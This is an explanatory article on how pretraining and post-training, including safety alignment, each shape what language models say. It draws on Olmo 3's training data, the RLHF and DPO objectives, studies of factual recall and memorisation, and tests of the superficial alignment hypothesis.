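# How pretraining and safety alignment each shape what language models say

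## What are pretraining and safety alignment, and how do they differ?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how a text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers train in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the network learns to continue passages from a huge collection of web pages, academic papers and computer code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, because both occur in real documents. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Safety alignment is the part of post-training that teaches the model what it should not say or do, and how to decline.

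A reader usually cannot tell from a model's answer which stage of training produced it. A wrong date probably comes from the web text used in pretraining, and a refusal to discuss a medicine probably comes from later training. A political opinion could come from either. The first step in telling them apart is to understand what each stage rewards.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities form its output distribution. To generate an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

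Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower the next-token loss:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is 4.61 for a probability of 0.01, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and zero for a probability of 1. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The loss has no term for truth, courtesy or harm, so a falsehood that appears on a thousand web pages affects the model in the same way as a fact that appears equally often.

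### The stages, by the example of Olmo 3

Most companies don't publish their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data for every stage of training along with checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. The amounts below are for Olmo 3 Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter version that answers without first writing out its reasoning.

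| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages (76%), academic PDFs (14%), code (7%), some mathematics and Wikipedia | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Selected web text, mathematics, code, questions with answers, example conversations | 100 billion tokens, then 50 billion with many long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.15 million prompts with answers to imitate | 3.4 billion tokens |
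| Preference optimisation | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | About 260,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts whose answers a program or another model can score | About 172,000 prompts |

Even the pretraining text is heavily curated. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, adult sites, text in other languages and duplicates. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the team repeated the best ones up to seven times in the training mix. Midtraining continues with the same loss on a smaller, higher-quality selection.

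*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) points out that SFT also keeps that loss. The training text changes to conversations in which one speaker is always a helpful assistant, and training raises the probability of that speaker's answers given the prompts. The model thus settles on one persona, or character, out of the many it saw in pretraining. Other models wrote many of the answers. The Olmo team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1, so Olmo partly imitates the manner of an earlier aligned model.

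In preference optimisation, developers take two answers to a prompt and train the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. In textbook accounts, human raters choose the better answer. For much of Olmo 3's data, the answer from a large model (Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters) counts as better, and the answer from a very small model of the same family counts as worse. A GPT model judged the rest of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that the contrast within a pair mattered more than the quality of the better answer, and they deliberately made the worse answers worse.

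In the last stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a verifier scores them. The verifier compares math answers with a known solution and runs tests on code. For open conversation, the verifier is another language model that gives a score between 0 and 1. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the average of its group. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25, and training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

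The order of the training stages varies between developers. Apertus 1.5, another model with open data, went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, according to *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models from stage to stage.

By token count, Olmo's pretraining is about 1,700 times the size of its SFT. Ratios like this make the superficial alignment hypothesis somewhat more plausible. It claims that knowledge comes almost wholly from pretraining and that post-training mainly selects style and format. But the ratio slightly overstates pretraining's share, because Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT started from a sibling of the base model that had already trained on 45.4 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Counting those tokens lowers the ratio to about 120. Token counts also don't measure effort. For the larger reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters,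 the base stages took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

### Where safety alignment sits

Olmo 3 includes safety alignment in two of its training stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning, rather than giving it a separate stage. Three public collections about safety and when to decline requests (CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak) supply about 110,000 of the SFT prompts, or 5%, and about 10% of the preference pairs. The reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category.

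The effect on behaviour roughly fits that division, as the stages after SFT greatly improved Olmo 3 Instruct's mathematics but did little for its safety. On the team's safety tests, the model scored 89.5 out of 100 after SFT, 89.9 after preference optimisation and 87.6 at the end. At the same checkpoints, it scored 65.1, 79.6 and 87.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

The reasoning model with 32 billion parameters does not fit this pattern. When the team extended its reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, again with no safety category in the data, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Perhaps the model that graded the open-ended conversations gave careful answers higher marks, or perhaps better reasoning helped the trained model recognise harmful requests. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, the label on a batch of training data does not reliably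 predict what training on it will change.

Many researchers call any post-trained model "aligned", and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) defines the word that way. Comparing a base model with its aligned version in this sense measures the effect of everything in post-training, and in Olmo's case 95% of the SFT prompts had nothing to do with safety. Researchers can attribute a difference to safety alignment only if they vary the safety data alone.

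### What preference training aims at

The classic form of preference optimisation, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a reward model on human comparisons. The reward model gives every answer y to a prompt x a number r(x,y). The language model then learns to write answers with a high reward while staying close to a reference model π_ref, usually its own state after SFT. In symbols, training looks for the π that maximises

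E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over answers that the model writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. The number β sets the size of the penalty for differing from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use to explain their own results:

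π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/β), divided by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so no other model does better.

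Suppose a user asks how to pick a lock. The reference model complies with probability 0.70, hedges with probability 0.25 and refuses with probability 0.05. A reward model trained to be cautious scores these answers 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 0.70 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Hedges | 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
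| Refuses | 0.05 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.89 |

With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying the old probabilities by these gives weights of 0.70, 0.68 and 1.00, and dividing each weight by their sum, 2.38, gives the fourth column. Halving β squares the multipliers, which makes refusal by far the most likely response.

The model does not refuse every time, even though refusing has the highest reward. The reference model rarely refuses, so always refusing would mean a large divergence from it. With β = 1, a model that always refused would get a reward of 3 minus a divergence of log(1/0.05), which is also about 3, for a total close to zero. The unchanged reference model scores 0.40, and the optimum scores 0.87.

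Answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives three correct compliant answers for every mistaken one, and the reward model scores both kinds the same, safety alignment makes both kinds rarer but leaves the ratio at three to one.

The other consequence is that an answer with zero probability stays at zero, because no multiplier can raise it. Real networks give every token some probability, so in practice an unlikely answer can become likely if its reward is high enough compared with its rivals'. An answer with a probability of one in a billion needs a reward about 21β higher than its rivals' to become as likely as an answer that was almost certain before.

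A newer method reaches for the same optimum without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves the formula for the reward, which gives r = β·log(π/π_ref) + β·log Z. In a comparison of two answers to one prompt the Z terms cancel, so the loss needs only the two models' own probabilities. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write it as

L = − log σ( β·log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

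where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Olmo 3 uses a variant that also divides by the length of each answer.

All of this describes the optimum of one objective, which a trained network may not reach. The network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it to refuse one request can also make it more likely to refuse similar ones. Training also stops early. Ettinger and colleagues found that adding preference pairs helped up to a point and then hurt, and they chose the amount by trial. Their reinforcement learning stage omits the KL term. Without that term, the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. The model stays near its starting point because each update is limited in size and the run ends.

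### How researchers tell the stages apart

The most common method is to compare a base model with its aligned version on the same task. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 such pairs to see which model's probabilities better predicted people's choices in bargaining and other games. This method requires few resources and can cover models from many developers. However, it works only for models whose base versions are public, which rules out the leading commercial ones, and it doesn't separate the effects of different stages of post-training.

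Checkpoints from each stage make it possible to study the stages separately. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several public chains that run from a base model through SFT and DPO to the final version, including those for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and four sizes of its predecessor, OLMo 2. Comparing two consecutive checkpoints shows what changed at that step, but not how much of the change came from the method, the dataset or what the model had already learned. The checkpoint names can also be misleading, because Olmo 3 was trained on 45.4 billion tokens of reasoning between its base model and its Instruct SFT checkpoint. One Olmo variant, RL-Zero, helps isolate the effect of the method because it goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first being trained to imitate an assistant.

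Controlled retraining gives the strongest evidence about causes. The researcher trains copies of one base model on different data and holds everything else fixed. Bhatia and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two SFT datasets, saving checkpoints along the way, so they could attribute differences in the models' opinions to the data. The Olmo team came close to isolating the effect of safety data. When they added safety examples to a small SFT mixture, the model's score on a coding test fell from 23.2 to 14.0. Adding examples of precise instruction-following lowered the same score to 14.6, so the smaller share of code in the mixture, or noise, is a more likely cause than caution. The weakness of retraining is that outsiders can afford it only for small models and short runs.

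Prompt format also complicates comparisons of base and aligned models. Aligned models take prompts in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers where each turn begins and ends, which a base model may never have seen in training. Bhatia and colleagues add "Response:" after the question so that base models will answer it. Shapira and colleagues end their prompts with a half-finished line of structured data for the model to complete. With looser wording, the total probability that base models gave to the permitted choices fell from about 90% to below 10%, which made the measurement useless.

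The base models' lead is real, but its size depends a good deal on the format. With each model in its usual format, the base model made the better predictions 9.7 times as often as its partner. The ratio fell to 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template. A study that found a smaller effect and did not control for format would deserve little trust.

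The Olmo team saw a starker case while preparing their midtraining data. In a short trial, they trained on example conversations with and without the special markers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 49.43 without the markers and 0 with them. It could still do arithmetic, but it had begun to include the markers in its answers, which mostly broke the program that looked for the result. When the team wrote the same template in ordinary words, the model scored 46.02.

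The last confound is harder to remove because it is in the base model. About 6% of Olmo 3's midtraining tokens are instructions with answers, and another 8% are reasoning traces, largely written by other models. Some of the instruction data comes from Tülu 3, an earlier post-training project that also supplied Olmo's later safety prompts, so the base model was probably already trained on refusals. Chatbots also influenced the pretraining data. The web text runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and the classifier that selected high-quality pages was trained partly on chatbot conversations as examples of quality.

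A base model of this kind already behaves somewhat like an assistant, so the difference between it and its aligned version understates the total effect of assistant-style data. Older base models are less affected. Ceron and colleagues include one, Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, but it has no post-trained version to compare it with.

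## How does pretraining turn word statistics into knowledge?

Pretraining contains no lesson that Paris is the capital of France. A model learns this because storing the link lowers its next-token loss.

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". At the start of training, the model can only predict tokens by how common they are, so it gives "the" a higher probability than "Paris". It soon learns to use grammar and topic to narrow the choice to names of cities. If it spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 cities, its loss on "Paris" is the natural log of 1,000, or 6.91. Only information specific to France can lower the loss further. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and its loss falls by the same amount whenever a similar sentence comes up.

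The loss also determines the size of each correction. The network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of −log p with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, so a training step pushes that score up in proportion to 1 − p. It pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. If "Paris" is the right token, the push is 0.999 when its probability is 0.001 and 0.1 when its probability is 0.9. The first few sentences about a fact therefore teach the model much more than the thousandth.

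These updates change parameters that the model also uses for other text, so later training can undo them. Chang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by inserting invented facts into pretraining text at intervals. Each exposure added a little knowledge, which then decayed, according to the summary in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). Whether a fact lasts depends on how soon it appears again in the training text.

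Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured the balance between repetition and forgetting. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but added book passages, biographies and test questions to one model's text, repeated up to 256 times. The same number of repeats led to weaker memorization in 500 billion tokens of text than in 100 billion. Memorization of material that appeared only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while material that appeared only in the last quarter was memorized more strongly than material spread over the whole run. The team chose at random which items to repeat and how often, so these differences come from exposure and not from some items being easier to learn.

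Nothing in this mechanism is specific to facts. If a political slogan often follows a party's name, it gains probability in the same way.

### Recall follows exposure

Researchers usually relate a model's recall of a fact to how often the fact appears in real training text by counting the documents or passages that mention both its subject and its object. The count is rough because a page can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital.

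*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the pretraining of OLMo-7B, an early Olmo model. In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and improved little over the next 1.5 trillion. At the end of that span, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recall was r = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was weak at 41 billion tokens but already strong at 125 billion.

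That figure averages over many facts at each frequency, and single facts are harder to predict. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency cut-off that best predicted whether the model recalls a fact. In English, a cut-off of 108 documents gave the right prediction for 82% of the facts, hardly better than predicting that the model recalls everything. In Catalan, the best cut-off was right for 63%.

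Many of the wrong predictions outside English involved rare facts that the model got right anyway, including 209 in Arabic. Liu and colleagues attribute these correct answers to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. The model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of their English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since they were most common for relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent.

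In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 small models on Wikipedia alone. To count mentions more accurately, they labelled the people, places and things in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both a fact's subject and its answer tracked the models' recall better than the number that mention either one, or the subject's page views, which earlier studies had used.

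Even with better counts, frequency left much unexplained about which facts the model got right. Between checkpoints of a model with 1 billion parameters, answers went from right to wrong for 5.2% of the facts that had come up more than 1,000 times, and from wrong to right for 8% of those that had come up ten times or fewer. Some of this turnover is probably noise, because a small shift in probability can change the top answer. Wording also seems to matter. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had more passages that named both parties outright, rather than using "he" or "the 47th president".

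Strong associations are also hard to override. Gottesman and colleagues put false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" before the matching question. Early in training, the model gave the false answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through Wikipedia it did so less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had often appeared together in the text.

Studies disagree on whether a larger model helps more with common facts or rare ones. Gottesman and colleagues found that increasing a model from 170 million to 1 billion parameters helped with facts that appeared in at least 100 passages but did little for rarer ones. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) also trained on Wikipedia and found nearly the reverse in *From Data to Knowledge*. Their models with about 400 million parameters beat those with about 200 million by 2 to 4 percentage points on facts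 with fewer than 1,024 matching sentences, but were not consistently better on more frequent ones.

The results may conflict because the tests differed. Gottesman and colleagues required the model to produce the answer, while Christoph and colleagues had it rank a list of options by probability. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the abilities to recognise and recall a fact emerge at different points in training, so a slightly larger model may begin to recognise rare facts before it can produce them.

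Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and checked the references automatically. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references roughly followed

quality = σ(α·log₁₀ P + β·log₁₀ S + γ)

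where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. As in the DPO loss, σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula accounted for 60% of the variation. In the Llama family, ten times as many parameters raised quality by about 0.22. Ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08 across all four families.

Smith and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to interference. A network stores more concepts than it has separate directions for, so its memories overlap and interfere with each other. Frequent mentions of a topic strengthen its signal, and a larger network has less background noise. These two effects add up, so a larger network can partly make up for a topic being rarely mentioned, and a small model asked about an obscure topic tends to invent references. The formula is consistent with this explanation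 but doesn't prove it, since other mechanisms could produce a similar curve.

### When many pairs become one relation

A model could lower its loss by storing each pair of names separately. For common relations, it often finds something more economical.

When a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", a middle layer represents Miles Davis as a vector s, a long list of numbers. The last layer produces another vector, o, from which the model gets "trumpet". The computation in between has many non-linear steps, but for some relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments, a single linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, gives almost the same result for nearly every musician. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines when such formulas appear.

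They fitted W and b for each of about two dozen relations, with only eight examples per relation. They then used the formula to edit one subject's vector to try to make the model give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. Each relation's score is the share of edits that worked. In OLMo, this score correlated more strongly with how often the subject and object appear together (r = 0.82) than with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59).

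The formulas became nearly perfect once a relation's pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. When in training the pairs reached that count made no difference, and some relations reached it within the first 41 billion of 2 trillion tokens.

Merullo and colleagues could also estimate how often a relation's objects appeared in the training text from how linear the relation was. The estimates were within a factor of ten in about 70% of cases. When they fitted the method on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, it was right in 65% of cases, against 42% for a version that used only the model's probabilities. Some estimates were far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

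A model can also recall facts by means other than a linear formula. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although only 44% of the edits worked for this relation and each star had appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues don't establish how the model recalls these facts.

### A worked example: which country is larger?

A statistical shortcut can produce the right answer without the relevant fact. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, tested models on questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" People write more about large countries. In the pretraining text of OLMo 2, the logarithm of a country's mentions correlates with the logarithm of its area at r = 0.62. If the two logarithms jointly followed a bell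 curve, naming the more frequent country would be right for about 71% of pairs. It fails for this pair:

| Basis for the answer | France | Brazil | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions in the text | 211.5 million | 67.3 million | France |
| Position in the question | First | Last | France, if the model favours the first |
| Area | 0.55 million km² | 8.51 million km² | Brazil |

To find out which basis a model used, Chan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders at many checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicts the model's choice from the log ratio of mentions so far, the log ratio of areas, and a constant preference for one position. For France and Brazil, the log ratios are +1.1 and −2.7, so frequency favors France and area favors Brazil. If the regression predicts much worse without one of these inputs, the model was probably relying on it.

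They first trained models with 163 million parameters on 1.1 billion tokens. Frequency dominated the answers at step 200 but had mostly lost its influence by step 1,000. The models' next strategy depended on how many sentences in the training text correctly compared countries by area. When these were 0.01% of the text, the models began to favour whichever country came first, or whichever came last, and kept doing so for the rest of training. At 0.1%, they also favoured position at first, but their answers began to follow area at around step 2,500. At 1%, they went straight from frequency to area.

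Chan and colleagues also evened out how often the text mentioned each country. The frequency phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned to answer by area sooner. This is good evidence that uneven mentions cause the shortcut, although choosing different documents also changed what the text was about.

Frequency comes first because a model needs token frequencies to predict any text at all. Area comes last because the model must have learned two facts and how to compare them. Position comes between them, which is odd because it is right exactly half the time when every pair appears in both orders, making it a worse guide than frequency. Relying on position may be a by-product of how models learn to copy words from the prompt, but Chan and colleagues leave this open.

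The same order appeared in OLMo 2, which trained on ordinary text without added comparisons. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never moved beyond relying on position. The 13-billion model began to follow area after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. Chan and colleagues gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, such as countries' economies and people's birth years, and asked for both the larger and the smaller item. After 9 billion tokens, frequency dominated in 15 of the 18 resulting tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. The more frequent name is usually wrong in those nine, so a model with partial knowledge of the answers would not favor it.

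Chan and colleagues call the last phase "the correct algorithm", which somewhat overstates the evidence. The regression shows that the answers follow real areas, but it doesn't show that the network retrieves two areas and compares them. In the main small-scale runs, the added sentences covered the same countries as the test, so those models could have memorised many comparisons. Frequency also still had some influence late in training, when the small models were more accurate if the right answer was the country mentioned more often.

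### Verbatim memorisation

The process that links two names can also store a whole passage word for word. A common test gives the model the first 32 tokens of a passage and checks whether it produces the next 32 exactly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that, by this test, Pythia-1B did much of its memorising early in training. Wei and colleagues found that models forget text they see only early on, so the passages they retain are probably ones that keep recurring during training. They also found that larger models need fewer repeats to memorise a passage.

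*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which Llama 3.1 70B generated a near-exact copy of a whole Harry Potter book. The model's parameters hold relationships between tokens that are strong enough to regenerate the book, not the book as a file, and courts have yet to settle whether that counts as a copy. In November 2025, a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of photographs.

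Models can't store most of their training text this way. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold about 25 billion bits. The Olmo 3 model of that size trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in its first stage, which leaves about one bit for every 235 tokens.

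A model's ability to recite a text is partly separate from its knowledge of what the text says. Wei and colleagues trained some models on exact copies of invented biographies and others on reworded versions. Given only a person's name, the larger model supplied the details better when trained on reworded versions, provided the biography had appeared many times in training. *Apertus* (2025) describes models trained with a loss that skips selected tokens, so they are never trained to predict every token in a passage. Even after 128 exposures, these models reproduced passages from old books no better than passages that were not in their training data.

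A model can lose facts when it keeps training on the same text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters went through one set of documents 100 times. Its loss fell and then levelled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is still gaining knowledge it can use.

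Post-training discourages models from reciting their training data. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone cut the share of book snippets that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced from 16.0% to 1.8%. The model still recalled famous texts about as well when asked, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the memorised text.

### Is this only statistical association?

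People who accept all these findings still disagree about what to call them. Sceptics say that models recombine patterns from their training text without learning what the text is about. The best-known name for this view comes from the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. Others reply that a model cannot predict so much text well without learning the structure behind it.

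The two views differ on whether a model should be able to relate things that never appear together in its training text. A model that has learned structure should be able to, but a table of word pairs has no entry for them.

Limited storage is one reason to expect models to learn structure. With one bit for every 235 tokens, a model gains more from storing a rule that covers many sentences than an entry that covers one. Morris and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models on larger and larger datasets. The models memorised individual texts until their capacity was full, then memorised less as they began to generalise.

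Word statistics can also contain the structure. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. They started from a measure of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

M(i,j) ≈ log[ P(i,j) / (P(i)·P(j)) ]

Here P(i,j) is the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of each word on its own. For two months, M depends almost entirely on the time between them, so April appears near May about as often as October appears near November. In a 12-by-12 table of these values, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves gives month k the coordinates cos(2πk/12) and sin(2πk/12),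 which places the twelve months evenly around a circle.

Simple word-embedding models, which learn only from counts of word pairs, arrange the months in the same circle as large language models do. Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months together, and the circle largely survived. Many other words, such as "snow", vary with the time of year, and their counts are enough to place the months. The model related months that never appeared together in its text through their associations with other words, so association and structure are not competing explanations in this example.

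*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test with artificial data. The test used a network of points in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one centre. The model learned every link between neighbouring points and the complete paths to some of the end points. It then had to write out the path from the centre to an end point whose path it had not seen.

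The first step is the difficult one, because the model must immediately choose the branch that leads to that end point. A model that only looks up neighbouring pairs would have to chain one lookup for every link in the path, and learning to do that without guidance should take time that grows exponentially with the path's length. Yet the models succeeded even on very large networks. Their internal vectors reflected how far apart two points were, even if those points never appeared together in training, so the models could find the right branch by picking the one closest to the end point. Limited storage can't fully explain why the models learned these distances, because they did so even when a table of links would have taken no more room.

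These were artificial tasks, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues note that results on similar reasoning in ordinary language are mixed. On the large networks, they also had to train the model on each link in both directions. Language models have the same weakness with facts. *The Future of Facts* notes that fine-tuning them on "A is B" does not teach them "B is A". Wei and colleagues also found a case where models learned only the pattern. They put questions from the WinoGrande reasoning test into the pretraining text and later asked them in a different format. The models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen.

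A model's knowledge comes from word statistics, as sceptics say, and some of it never becomes more than a stored pattern. But "only recombines patterns" is too strong for a model that represents the months as a circle or finds a path absent from its training data. The amount of structure a model learns varies by relation. In OLMo-7B, a single linear formula maps most countries to their largest cities, but no linear formula maps stars to their constellations well, even though the model recalls those too.

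## Does alignment teach a model anything new?

If pretraining already supplies facts and some of the structure that connects them, post-training may have little left to teach. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) first stated the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment only shows it which "subdistribution of formats" to use, meaning which of the many kinds of text it has seen suits a conversation with a user.

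If they are right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote 200 itself. On 300 test prompts, crowd workers rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Only 13 of the training examples showed the assistant declining all or part of a request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse when the bad intent was only implied.

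This experiment showed how little data a strong base model needs before people like its answers, but it didn't show how the training changed those answers.

### Comparing the models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared an aligned model's token choices with its base model's predictions. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the token that the aligned model had chosen.

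On average for Llama 2, the aligned model's token was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and it was among the base model's three most likely at 92.2%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8% "shifted", though they put the share of shifted tokens slightly lower, at 5% to 7%, for the three pairs of models they compared. Most shifted tokens set the tone or structure of an answer, like "However", "Thank" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and caveats, like "cannot" and "sorry", and they were more common near the start of an answer. In an answer about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about its size were also the base model's most likely tokens.

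These percentages understate the effect of post-training. The base model always continued a text that the aligned model had begun, and a good opening makes a good continuation much easier. The count also gives every token the same weight, but 6% of a 200-token answer is 12 tokens, which is enough to turn an explanation into a refusal.

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the good opening without any training. Their prompt, URIAL, contains general instructions and three example conversations in an assistant's style. With it, strong base models matched or beat some aligned ones in their tests. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found a smaller effect on controversial questions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated the base model's helpfulness at 2.21 without the prompt and 4.00 with it, compared with 4.78 for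 the aligned model.

To bring the base model's answers closer to the aligned model's, Lake and colleagues gave it examples of the aligned model's answers and a summary of the answer it should produce. They drew five answers per question and kept the one with the most words in common with the aligned model's. On one set of questions the overlap was 0.33, almost the same as the average overlap between two answers from the aligned model itself, 0.34. On the other set it was 0.31, against 0.36. Lake and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't extend what the base model can produce. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the summaries supplied much of the content and the base model's best of five answers was compared with the aligned model's average. The experiment does show that the base model can write in the aligned style when it is given the content.

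They also examined why aligned models give less varied answers. Five answers to a controversial question had an average overlap of 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the aligned model. But the aligned model's answers were about 11 times as long, and many more of them presented both sides, where the base model just argued for yes or no. Anything in a base answer that the aligned answer lacked was usually unhelpful. So for questions like these, much of the variety found across the base model's answers appears within each aligned answer. The loss of variety between answers still matters when the goal is to reflect the spread of human responses.

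### What the last layer can reproduce

A language model's final step multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get a score for every token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything before this step in Llama 2 and trained only a correction ΔW, so that the scores became

(W + ΔW)·h

Chen and colleagues chose the correction ΔW to make the base model's predictions as close as possible to Llama 2 Chat's. This correction can make an answer more likely to open with "To find" than with a heading, but it can't change how the network combines the earlier tokens. They therefore call whatever it reproduces "superficial knowledge".

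| Test | Parameters | Base | Base with ΔW | Aligned | Gain reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (GSM8K) | 7 billion | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 53% |
| | 13 billion | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 | 62% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 94% |
| | 13 billion | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 7 billion | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
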